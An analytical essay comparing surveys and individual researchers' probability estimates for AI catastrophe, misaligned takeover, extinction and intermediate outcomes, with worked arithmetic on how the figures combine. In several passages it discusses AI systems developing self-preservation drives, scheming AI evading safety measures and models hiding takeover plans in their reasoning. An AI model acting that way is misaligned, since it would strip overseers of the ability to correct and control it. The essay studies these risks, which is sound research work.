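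Each answer is a proper outcome split. Grace and colleagues report a median of 10% for "extremely good", and for "extremely bad" a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. A survey by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, with 524 researchers and the same five grades, gives an idea of the middle of the scale. Its medians, from best to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%. (They add up to 75%, as separate medians often will.)

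In 2023, most respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely good" outcomes.

The grades classify futures by how well humans do, regardless of who is in charge, which makes it hard to use them to fill in the outcome grid. Finnveden's scenario, in which humans have a utopia in the solar system and an AI controls everything else, could count as "extremely good". A worldwide human dictatorship with obedient AI might be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad", depending on the respondent's view of dictatorship. Aligned, mixed and misaligned outcomes can each fall under several grades, whether one power is in control or many.

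AI Impacts also randomly assigned respondents one of three more direct questions. The first group estimated how likely it is that advances in AI will one day wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second group estimated the probability of the same outcome being caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third group answered the first question with "within the next 100 years" added.

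| What respondents estimated | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" grade on the five-grade scale | 5% | 38% |

The second row should be lower than the first, because inability to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment. Respondents may have rated it higher because a named cause is easier to picture. The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the difference, though, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share who gave 10% or more was only four points higher in the second row, at 51% compared with 47%, but that was enough to move the median to 10%.

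The second wording is also the closest of the four to misaligned takeover, so the anomaly makes it hard to estimate takeover's share of AI catastrophes from these medians. Dividing the second wording's median by the first's gives an impossible 200%.

Wording also affects the means. The mean was 16.2% for the first question but 9% for the "extremely bad" grade, even though that grade could include disasters other than extinction and respondents had to assume that advanced AI exists. Respondents probably gave the last grade less because they had to split 100% among five grades.

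AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says nobody knows how much of these figures is literal extinction and how much is disempowerment or something similar, though some written comments suggest that the extinction part is small. The *FAQ* also warns that readers may shorten the full description to "risk of extinction", and some have done so. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the third question's mean, 14.4%, as the average researcher's estimate of extinction risk within 100 years, without mentioning disempowerment.

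AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and announced in October 2025 that results were coming soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. Kauk asked 241 language models the question in its first wording and got a median answer of 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

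The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk itself, since nearly a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models' answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. The models also had to pick the most likely cause, and 88% of the answers named loss of control. This figure doesn't measure how much of the risk the models attributed to takeover, because a model that gave loss of control 40% and three other causes 20% each would pick loss of control every time.

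The same question can produce much higher estimates from a different group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event and who answered a slightly altered version beforehand.

### Tools and agents

Two people can give the same overall probability of a bad outcome but fear different things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, and found that their views fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that humans will always be able to switch off an AI that misbehaves. People in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent, and expect advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation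 and control.

Of the respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, and 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

Somebody firmly in the "tool" cluster would put almost no probability in the misaligned column of the grid. If they gave 5% to an extremely bad outcome, they would presumably be thinking of misuse, accidents and war between humans. Somebody in the "agent" cluster could give the same 5% and mean AI takeover. Field measured agreement, not probability, so the clusters can't be used to divide up anyone's total.

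Field also found that the least concerned experts knew least about safety research. In the sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts would be a good place to start. That may be right, but the experts' lack of concern could instead explain their lack of knowledge, since people who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it. The contrast with safety researchers also depends on about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship.

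### Asking about misalignment directly

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports an older, smaller survey whose questions came closer to asking about misaligned outcomes. In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere, and 44 replied. The first question asked how likely the future is to be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The second asked how likely the same outcome is because of AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

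The medians were 20% and 30%, and the means about 30% and 40%. Some respondents said their second answer was higher because AI companies might ignore a technical solution even if researchers found one, or because aligned AI might always be less capable, so that competition ends in disaster. One person answered 20% and 90%, reasoning that safety research is necessary but nowhere near sufficient.

The ambiguity here was in "drastically less". One respondent wasn't sure whether it meant a wonderful future that could have been far better or a ruined world, and tried to give an answer between the two. Another answered 50% to the second question but would have said about 15% on a narrower reading, because the broader one included futures where nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI. Someone else pointed out that what the deployers want may itself be bad for the world, in which case AI that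 doesn't do what they want could be an improvement.

Three awkward cases show how differently these surveys draw the line around a bad outcome.

| Bad outcome | AI takes over but people live comfortably | Permanent human tyranny with obedient AI | Disaster from which humanity recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026: extinction or disempowerment | Counts on most readings | Unclear | Doesn't count |
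| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues: AI outside human control | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts if control was lost for a while |
| Forecasting Research Institute, Wave 9: a tenth of humanity dies | Doesn't count | Counts only if AI kills enough people | Counts |
| Grace and colleagues: "extremely bad" grade | Probably doesn't count | Unclear | Probably doesn't count |
| Grace and colleagues: inability to control AI | Counts if the disempowerment is severe | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
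| 2022 tournament: extinction | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Bensinger, second question | Counts if most of the future's value is lost | Doesn't count if the AI does what the tyrant wants | Doesn't count |

Bensinger's second question fits misaligned takeover best, because it is about bad outcomes caused by misalignment. But it also includes mixed outcomes in which human values get a small share of a very large future. None of the questions in the table distinguishes one misaligned AI from many.

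### Multiplying one survey by another

The median respondent in 2020 gave takeover 50% of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the median estimate of the total probability at the 2026 summit was 25%. Multiplying these gives 12.5%, but that may not be a sound estimate of the chance of a misaligned takeover this century, because the two figures come from different surveys.

Nobody asked either group for that number, and it is hard to trust because the 50% is more than five years older than the 25% and comes from a different set of people. The product would be 17.5% if specialists now attribute 70% of the danger to takeover, or 7.5% if worry about human dictators has lowered that share to 30%.

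The definitions don't match either. The 50% is a share of AI-caused catastrophes, while the 25% covers catastrophes from any cause. Under rapid progress, LEAP's median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI. Multiplying by that fraction lowers the product to 8.3%, but it also adds a third group of people with a third definition. The 2020 takeover scenarios also included one in which humanity loses only some of its influence, which many summit attendees might not have called disempowerment.

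Even with one group, one year and one definition, multiplying medians would be risky. Take two imaginary panels of three people each.

| | Total risk | Takeover's share of it | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 5%, 25%, 60% | 20%, 90%, 50% | 1%, 22.5%, 30% |
| Second panel | 5%, 25%, 60% | 90%, 20%, 50% | 4.5%, 5%, 30% |

In both panels, the median probability of a bad outcome is 25% and the median share of that probability assigned to takeover is 50%, so multiplying the medians gives 12.5%. But the actual median probability of takeover is 22.5% in the first panel and 5% in the second. It depends on how each person's two estimates are paired, which we can't learn from two separate surveys.

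The alternative is to ask one group directly how likely a bad outcome is. Bensinger did roughly that in 2021 and got 30%, more than twice the product. His respondents could count a merely disappointing future as a loss.

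## Individual researchers' public breakdowns

Several people who work on AI risk have published estimates of both the total risk and its parts, mostly in blog posts and the comments under them. Because each breakdown comes from one person, readers don't have to guess how the answers pair up, and the definitions stay more or less the same within it. The numbers are rough, as most of these people admit.

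### Twenty-two, twenty or forty-six per cent

Paul Christiano, whose *What failure looks like* supplied two of the scenarios in the 2020 survey, posted a list of probabilities in April 2023. He had quoted a few figures on a podcast and then seen people misinterpret them. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model*, a post that redraws the list as diagrams, gives every line of it. Three of the lines are totals:

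- AI takeover: 22%. Of this, 15 points are for AI that humans build, including anything that happens before human mental work is basically obsolete. The other 7 are for a later takeover, in which the AI that humans build doesn't seize control but goes on to build smarter AI, and control is lost further down the line.
- Most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete: 20%. Takeover accounts for 11 points, and other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, for 9.
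- Humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years: 46%. This is the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without one, and another 15% for other mistakes made while technology is changing very fast. People might drive themselves crazy, set up a permanent dystopia or make unwise commitments.

The totals overlap, so they can't simply be added. In their sum of 88%, a takeover that kills most people is counted three times. Removing the overlaps gives a split into mutually exclusive outcomes.

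| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people live | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9% |
| No takeover, most people live, and the future is irreversibly damaged anyway | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The figures don't fit together exactly because, as a reader noticed, the 11% for deaths has a ten-year limit and the 22% for takeover doesn't. If there were a further 3% chance of a takeover that killed most people after the ten years, the top two rows would be 14% and 8%. Christiano replied that nearly all the takeover probability falls within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to make the distinction. The 9% also slightly overstates the chance of permanent damage, because "most" means more than half, and a war that killed 60% of humanity might leave survivors who could rebuild. Christiano said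 he had implicitly treated mass death without a takeover as about as likely as extinction, and wasn't sure that was right.

People are most likely to misread the bottom row. A 54% chance that humanity has not ruined its future within ten years is a much weaker claim than a 54% chance of an aligned outcome. It covers worlds where AI serves everyone, worlds where rival states are still arguing after ten years, and worlds ruled by a dictatorship that could still fall. It may also include a comfortable future that achieves only a small part of what it could have. To divide the 54% further, Christiano would have needed something like Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger's graded scale, which runs from strong utopia to strong dystopia.

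The other rows also include some aligned AI. If a tyrant's AI does exactly what the tyrant wants, it is aligned with its makers, and the resulting permanent dystopia belongs in the 15%. An obedient AI that helps one country destroy another belongs in the 9%. So if alignment is defined relative to an AI's makers, the 54% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for alignment. The table gives only an upper limit of 78%, the share of futures without a takeover.

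Christiano expects people to survive half of all takeovers, and thinks survival depends mostly on AIs caring a small amount about humans. He suggests ECL, acausal trade, commonsense morality or just complicated and messy values as possible causes of that care. An AI that sets aside a little for humans for this reason is close to Finnveden's solar-system utopia, so some of the 11% he gives to takeovers that people survive may be mixed rather than wholly misaligned. Anyone using the 11% in an argument about ECL should be careful, because ECL is already one of the reasons behind it.

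Christiano asked readers to treat all these percentages as having half a significant figure, since he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI was related to his day job, and he advised against deferring even to that. One commenter, whose own estimate was 80% to 90%, had believed that Christiano's was nearer 20% than 50%. The list clarified that his estimate was about 20% for takeover and about 50% for ruin.

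### An economy that stops serving people

Andrew Critch, who wrote the "Production Web" and "Flash economy" stories, published a much more pessimistic breakdown in 2024. He estimated a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first few artificial general intelligences (AGIs) in a way that leads to extinction, a further 50% chance of a slower extinction afterwards, and a 15% chance of survival.

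The 50% is for what Critch calls industrial dehumanization. The scenario starts with AI that works as intended and can do any job on request. Companies automate one industry after another, until the automated industries can supply each other with everything they need and no longer depend on people as workers or customers. The industries that only humans need, such as farming, health care and education, shrink. Eventually pollution, exhausted resources or armed conflict kills everyone, with the last deaths probably between 2040 and 2050.

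Critch thinks people would allow this because a minority would be content with it. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept machines as humanity's successors, an attitude he calls successionism, and to gain power as the machine economy grows, until they die as well. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he concludes that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel all right about causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. These conversations are weak evidence of what the same people would do with real power, or of how many would keep the opinion once their own children were in danger.

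One reader questioned whether the two routes to extinction were separate. To kill everyone within the next decade after a loss of control, the reader argued, AI would need technology so advanced that attack was far easier than defence. With such technology, humanity would be unlikely to die slowly of industrial decline, because somebody would use it, deliberately or by accident, and kill everyone quickly, even if people kept control of their AIs.

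Critch replied that the 35% already includes any extinction that begins with a loss of control, even if ruined industries are the direct cause of death. The 50% covers only futures in which no such loss occurs. He agreed that an extinction complete by 2035 would most likely come from losing control, but his forecast runs to 2050. His reply resolves the worry about double counting, but it doesn't really address the other half of the objection, that a world full of obedient AI and terrible weapons might not last long enough for an economy to displace people. Critch lists armed conflict among the ways the slow process could end, so he could count some of those wars, but the 50% would then be mainly a forecast of everything that might go wrong after the first AGIs, rather than of the effects of industry.

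Another reader pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. If the process takes years, they have time to notice it, and AI could help them agree on what is happening and what to do. Critch assumes that this usually fails. Outside the 35% of futures in which humanity loses control of its first AGIs, he assigns 50 of the remaining 65 percentage points to slow extinction. He therefore thinks humanity has about a 77% chance of dying out even if it keeps control of those AGIs.

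The same calculation for Christiano gives a very different result, about 36%. He puts 15% on takeover by human-built AI, and 31 of the remaining 85 percentage points go to later takeovers, mass death and other permanent damage. The comparison is crude, because some of the wars he counts could break out before anyone knows whether the first AIs are under control, and because his period ends ten years after powerful AI arrives. Even so, the two disagree at least as much about what follows the first powerful AIs as about the AIs themselves.

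Critch's 50% is hard to place in the outcome grid. He describes the process as multipolar and as "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans", so it belongs in the row for many powers. But the AIs may be obeying their owners perfectly, in which case the outcome could count as aligned with what those owners want, even though it is about as far as possible from what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. This 50% makes up more than half of his 85% probability of doom, so most of that 85% does not refer to rogue AI.

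Critch's 15% also differs from Christiano's 54%. Critch thinks that humans must keep some economic or political power over machines to survive, and that they have about a 15% chance of doing so. His breakdown has no equivalent of Christiano's 11%, in which AI has taken over and most people survive.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong gave a milder version of the same ordering, with about 40% on gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy together, and about 10% on direct takeover by scheming AI after safety measures. None of these outcomes would necessarily kill anyone.

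### Dividing up the good futures

Christiano and Critch give a lot of detail about disasters and a single figure for everything else. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) gives slightly more detail about the other outcomes. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Like Christiano, he published his list after someone misinterpreted him in a dispute.

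He starts from a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he sees "an additional 30% chance" that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. The AIs might be partially misaligned or loyal to a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or an engineered plague might come first.

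If the 30% applies to the remaining 80% of futures, as the "if" suggests, it adds 24 points. Permanent loss then totals 44%, and 56% of futures escape it, which is remarkably close to Christiano's 46% and 54%. (If Alexander meant 30 points of the whole, the division is 50 and 50.)

Alexander also gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 looks like utopia to the people living in it, and a 20% chance that it looks like utopia to us as well. The other 20 points cover futures such as very effective bread and circuses, where people are happy but have given up important parts of the human condition. If all the utopias fall within the 56%, another 16% is left for futures that are neither ruined nor wonderful. But a civilization content with bread and circuses might well have curtailed its potential, so some of those 20 points may belong in the 24% instead. If all of them do, that remainder grows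 from 16% to 36%.

Alexander's "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, is fairly described as 20%, but he assigns only another 20% to futures that would look like utopia to people alive today.

Alexander settled on his 20% estimate before he thought an international pause in AI development was realistic. He now gives the United States and China a 40% chance of agreeing on a well-designed pause in time. If a pause removed all the danger, his estimate should fall to 12%. He keeps it at 20% partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that were already fairly safe, and because much of a pause's effect is to delay the danger. He also doesn't want to quote a number like 18%, and admits that he may be too attached to a figure that sounds neither too high nor too low. Another writer also let overall judgment override a calculation. This writer assigned probabilities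 to eleven claims that people make against AI doom, calculated a 37.5% chance of doom, and then lowered the result because it seemed far too high.

Both Christiano and Alexander assume that people will make some effort to prevent a disaster. Without that effort, Christiano would raise his probability of takeover by human-built AI from 15% to about 50%, and his probability of an eventual takeover to perhaps 80% or 90%. He doubted that the idea of "no effort" was coherent, since even a company with no interest in safety wants a product that does what customers ask. Alexander would raise his estimate from 20% to 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as normal commercial incentives encouraged them to.

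Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, focuses on this dependence in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He describes five levels of effort and puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, the most ambitious, and 75% under Plan E, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. These estimates are conditional on the plan, so someone who thought Plans A and E equally likely, and ruled out the rest, would put the overall risk at 41%, far from the estimate for either plan.

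### Who survives a takeover

Greenblatt also wrote Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI took control. He expects about half of the people then alive to die, on average, and puts the probability of extinction at around 25%. These figures imply that about a third of people die, on average, in takeovers that don't cause extinction. He counts an outcome as extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years as a result of the takeover. People who have agreed to become software count as alive, and so does a humanity that makes an informed choice to change into something else.

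Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, has put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, and he mostly agrees with Greenblatt about how deadly a takeover would be. If he accepts exactly Greenblatt's 25% chance that a takeover would end in extinction, his estimates imply roughly a 9% chance of a takeover that ends in extinction and a 26% chance of one that leaves survivors.

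In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees about intermediate death tolls, expecting either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He argues that because humans would fight back, AIs could kill them as a side effect of industrial growth only if humans lost all their power almost at once. He also doubts that every misaligned AI would calmly reason that keeping humans alive takes few resources. He assigns 29% to extinction or the survival of a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, 8% to a superintelligence that kills between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to one that kills fewer than 1%.

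Levin says this comes to an expected death toll of about 89% given a takeover. That works only if "takeover" covers just the 29% and the 8%. If half of humanity dies, on average, in the futures that make up the 8%, the expected toll is (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%. Any takeover that kills almost nobody would fall in the remaining 63%, which the calculation leaves out. If such takeovers made up 10 of those 63 points, the figure would drop to about 70%.

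The number of people who die may have little effect on who ends up with the galaxy. Greenblatt says that moderate disagreements about that number shouldn't usually change what anyone does, and Christiano said in 2023 that it made little difference to his own priorities. But it greatly affects how people understand the word "doom". One of Christiano's readers reported that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had told a podcast that his probability of doom was about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 at least 9%. Extinction within a few decades would then make up three-quarters of doom or more. The reader thought this share far too high and offered 60% and 10% instead, which would make it a sixth. On Christiano's list, the share is at most 20 out of 46, or 43%, and it is lower if some people often survive when "most people" die.

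### Lower estimates, and estimates from the laboratories

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. One reviewer replied with a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity. The reviewer multiplies chances in the same way as Cappelen and colleagues, but with five ways to avoid disaster:

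- Nobody builds superintelligent agents: 10%.
- Ordinary training turns out to be enough to align them: 70%.
- Researchers find better methods that work: 70%.
- An AI tries something terrible before it is strong enough, and people shut the technology down: 60%.
- The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone: 20%.

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Alignment works in about 82% of all futures, and ordinary training alone is enough in 63% of all futures.

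The reviewer disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares most over that 63. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced a species that invented birth control. The reviewer answers that evolution selected for fitness, never for caring about fitness, and couldn't plan ahead, whereas developers are trying to produce friendly goals and can test for them in many situations. The reviewer adds that the written reasoning of models at the time contained no takeover plans, and that those models weren't yet capable enough to hide such plans. This is decent evidence about those models, but much weaker evidence about systems that can hide their reasoning.

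The two 70% estimates are also optimistic. If ordinary training fails, cleverer methods should be less likely to succeed, just as Grossi's survival stories depend on one another. Lowering the second estimate from 70% to 40% doubles the risk to 5.2%.

The 2.6% leaves out most of what worries the reviewer. The chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way is about 8%, three times as high, and the reviewer thinks that most of the value humanity stands to lose is in futures that go tolerably but fall well short of what they could have been. Anyone who quoted only the 2.6% would be describing a cheerful person, which on this subject the reviewer is not. ("Totally fucking insane" is the reviewer's description of a one-in-forty risk.)

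The philosopher Will MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, also thinks the book goes too far. He calls the existential risk from AI takeover high but not extremely high, for example 1% to 40%, and he also regards human coups and other concentrations of power as problems of similar size. The reviewer's 2.6%, Alexander's 20%, Christiano's 22% and Shlegeris's 35% all fit in that range, which excludes little besides confidence that takeover will or won't happen.

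People at the leading AI companies have mostly given totals. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger's figure is for a specific event, but it could include extinction from an engineered plague as well as from a takeover, and it excludes a takeover that spares people. Amodei's could cover nearly anything in the bottom half of Alexander's list. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has given 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who produces such a number is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

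Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, has published a breakdown of bad outcomes without numerical probabilities. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes five families: catastrophic misuse, misalignment, concentration of power among a few humans, a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess". The last is a catch-all in which many smaller problems combine, much as several structural causes and one trigger produced the First World War. Barak thinks a good outcome is more likely than not, and that if things do go badly, the hot mess is the most likely cause.

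Barak's categories deliberately overlap, and the hot mess can contain some of all the others, so a forecaster's percentages for them need not add up to 100. He also defines a bad outcome more broadly than most. He would not call a future good if AI, or a small group of unelected people, controlled humanity, even if everyone was well off. The 11% that Christiano assigns to takeovers with survivors would therefore count as bad by Barak's definition.

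### Who has changed their mind

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His main reason is that AI may soon fully automate AI research, so that each improvement supplies more and better researchers to make the next. He thinks this could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. In November, Constantin (2026) reported his estimate in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

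In 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover ever happening at 22%. If that total still held, a 10% risk next year would leave only 12 percentage points for all later years combined. He thinks the dangerous step could easily be several years away, so his total has presumably gone up. He doesn't seem to have published an updated version of the full list. In September he wrote that if humanity permanently loses control of superintelligence, "most people could die", which is consistent with his earlier even split between takeovers that kill most people and takeovers that don't.

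Alexander has reconsidered his 20% and kept it. Critch does not appear to have replaced his figures from 2024. Of the 35% he gave to loss of control, he assigned 28 points to events before 2030 that would make extinction inevitable. If that part of the forecast is wrong, it will start to look wrong fairly soon, although people may not be able to tell at the time whether extinction has become inevitable.

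### The breakdowns side by side

The table below shows these breakdowns as percentages in the same four columns. "Neither" means no takeover and no other lasting ruin. The last column overlaps with the first two, so only the first three should add up to 100. Figures in italics are sums or remainders calculated from the forecaster's numbers, and a blank means the forecaster gave no figure. Hubinger, Amodei and Hinton are missing because each gave a single probability of disaster without breaking it down.

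The table omits the number of powers because only Critch specifies it. It also omits mixed outcomes because nobody gives them a separate probability. Alexander comes closest, but he groups partial misalignment with tyranny and war.

| | AI takeover | Lasting ruin without takeover | Neither | Most or all people die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 22 | *24* | *54* | 20 |
| Christiano, 2026 | about 10 next year | | | |
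| Critch, 2024 | 35 (only if it leads to extinction) | 50 | 15 | 85 |
| Alexander, 2026 | 20 (AI that wants to eliminate humanity) | *24*, including partly misaligned AI | *56* | *at least 20* |
| Reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2.6 | about 8 | *89* | |
| LessWrong commenter | about 10 | about 40 | | |
| Shlegeris | about 35 in ten years | | | *9* (extinction through takeover) |
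| Levin | *37* | | | 29 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 7 to 75, depending on effort | | | |
| MacAskill | 1 to 40 | | | |
| Buterin | | | *88* | at least 9 by 2050 |
| Buterin's critic | | | *40* | 10 by 2050 |
| Barak, 2026 | | | over 50 | |

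## Estimates for outcomes between success and takeover

Christiano's 15% for other lasting damage and Critch's 50% for slow extinction are not estimates of the chance that human values shape only part of the future. Other people have estimated the chances of intermediate outcomes, but like AI Impacts' five grades, their estimates mostly concern how good the future will be and don't specify who will control it.

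### A scale with seven grades

Soares and Bensinger's scale, published in 2022, grades the fate of the whole reachable universe, meaning everything humanity could get to before it ran into the limits set by cosmic expansion or the defended borders of an alien civilization. Bensinger asked Soares how likely each grade was in four scenarios:

- Humans solve every problem involved in aiming superintelligent AI at what they would ideally want.
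- Humans never build advanced AI or greatly increase their own intelligence.
- A random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem turns up tomorrow and takes over.
- Humans build superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with what they would ideally want.

Soares's vague intuition is that value falls by a large factor at each step down this list, as long as the humans in the second scenario stay in control. He doubts they would, giving them a 20% chance of keeping their part of the universe, a 50% chance of losing it to evolved aliens and a 30% chance of losing it to a misaligned AI that aliens built. The table converts his odds for the second scenario into percentages, with and without the risk of losing control.

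| Grade | What it takes | Humans never build superintelligence | The same, if humans also keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 3% | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilizations | 15% | 68% |
| Pretty Good | Worse, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 21% | 3% |
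| Conscious Meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, and with a lot of conscious experience | 15% | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 42% | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 3% | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

Soares calls these "ass numbers" and expects some of them to be inconsistent. The middle column averages over the three possible rulers, so it also shows roughly what he expects from aliens. If a misaligned alien AI always produces Unconscious Meh, the averages add up only if evolved aliens have about a 40% chance of producing Pretty Good, about a 50% chance of producing one of the two Mehs, and very little chance of producing either utopia.

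The 68% for Weak Utopia is less encouraging than it sounds because the grade covers a very wide range of outcomes. Soares also thinks that giving up superintelligence for good would make the future orders of magnitude worse than it could have been. A future that achieves a thousandth of what was possible can therefore still be a Weak Utopia, so the grade doesn't show how much of its potential humanity would lose.

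One reader complained that the first scenario was good by definition and the last one bad by definition. That is nearly true of the first, since an AI aimed at what people would ideally want should produce something close to it. But the last scenario could in principle include plenty of mixed outcomes, because an AI that permanently takes control is misaligned in this sense whether it does something slightly or wildly different from what people wanted. Soares is still highly confident that this scenario ends in Unconscious Meh.

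### Why Soares expects so little middle ground

His main reason is that a future has to meet many separate conditions to be good by human standards, and a mind whose goals came from somewhere else would meet them only by luck. He gives evolved aliens a better chance than AIs because they may have come to care about strangers the way humans did. Human ancestors depended on people outside their own families and weren't clever enough to calculate exactly when kindness would benefit them, so they ended up being kind more generally. AI developers, by contrast, select for whatever makes a system capable soonest. Soares thinks the resulting goals would have much less in common with human ones, and that the AI might satisfy them best by filling the universe with copies of some tiny molecular structure.

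He also doubts that many such AIs would be conscious, because he regards human consciousness as something of an accident of evolutionary history. He is about 90% confident that, out of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% would be conscious. His remaining doubt is mostly about whether the theory is right, and if it is, he expects almost none of them to be conscious. He therefore considers Unconscious Meh more likely than Conscious Meh. His reasoning relies on a model of consciousness that he describes as incomplete and doesn't set out.

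A commenter gave quite different numbers for misaligned AI: 10% for Conscious Meh, 60% for Unconscious Meh and 30% for Weak Dystopia. Before adjusting for other people's opinions, the commenter would have rated the last two about equally likely. The commenter argued that developers often train AI to predict humans, or to pursue some other goal that is meaningful to people but not quite what they value. Optimizing hard for such a goal tends to make it a worse proxy for what people value, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The resulting AI might care about conscious minds and still treat them terribly.

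The reply was that a working conscious mind is itself a complicated target. Many more unconscious arrangements of matter than conscious ones bear some relation to predicting humans, and an AI that cared only about paperclips would also be excellent at predicting humans. This is a good answer to the view that understanding people leads to caring about them. It is a weaker answer to the view that training on human material will leave traces in an AI's goals as well as its abilities. Neither side had much evidence about whether training does this.

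The commenter disagrees with Soares about how bad misaligned AI would be and assigns no probability to the top three grades. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is part of a wider dispute over whether futures run by such AIs would be worth much. One argument in that dispute is that aligned AIs are more likely than unaligned ones to want to create new conscious beings.

Christiano's estimates look much more hopeful, since he expects most people to survive half of all takeovers, but he and Soares could still agree about the grade. The grade is for the reachable universe as a whole, so it hardly depends on whether eight billion people live or die. If an AI spares humanity and fills a billion galaxies with squiggles, the outcome is still Unconscious Meh, or close to it.

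### How much a surviving civilization might lose

Soares's first scenario assumes that AI pursues what people would ideally want. Will MacAskill worries that people who keep control of their AI may never ask it to do that. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes "Surviving" from "Flourishing". Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, which could come from extinction or permanent disempowerment, for example. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. He puts Surviving above 80% and Flourishing below 10%.

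Taking those as exactly 80% and 10%, eliminating the danger of catastrophe would make a future worth 10% of the best one 20 points more likely, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%. With S for Surviving and F for Flourishing, the ratio between the two gains is:

S(1 − F) / (F(1 − S)) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.2) = 36

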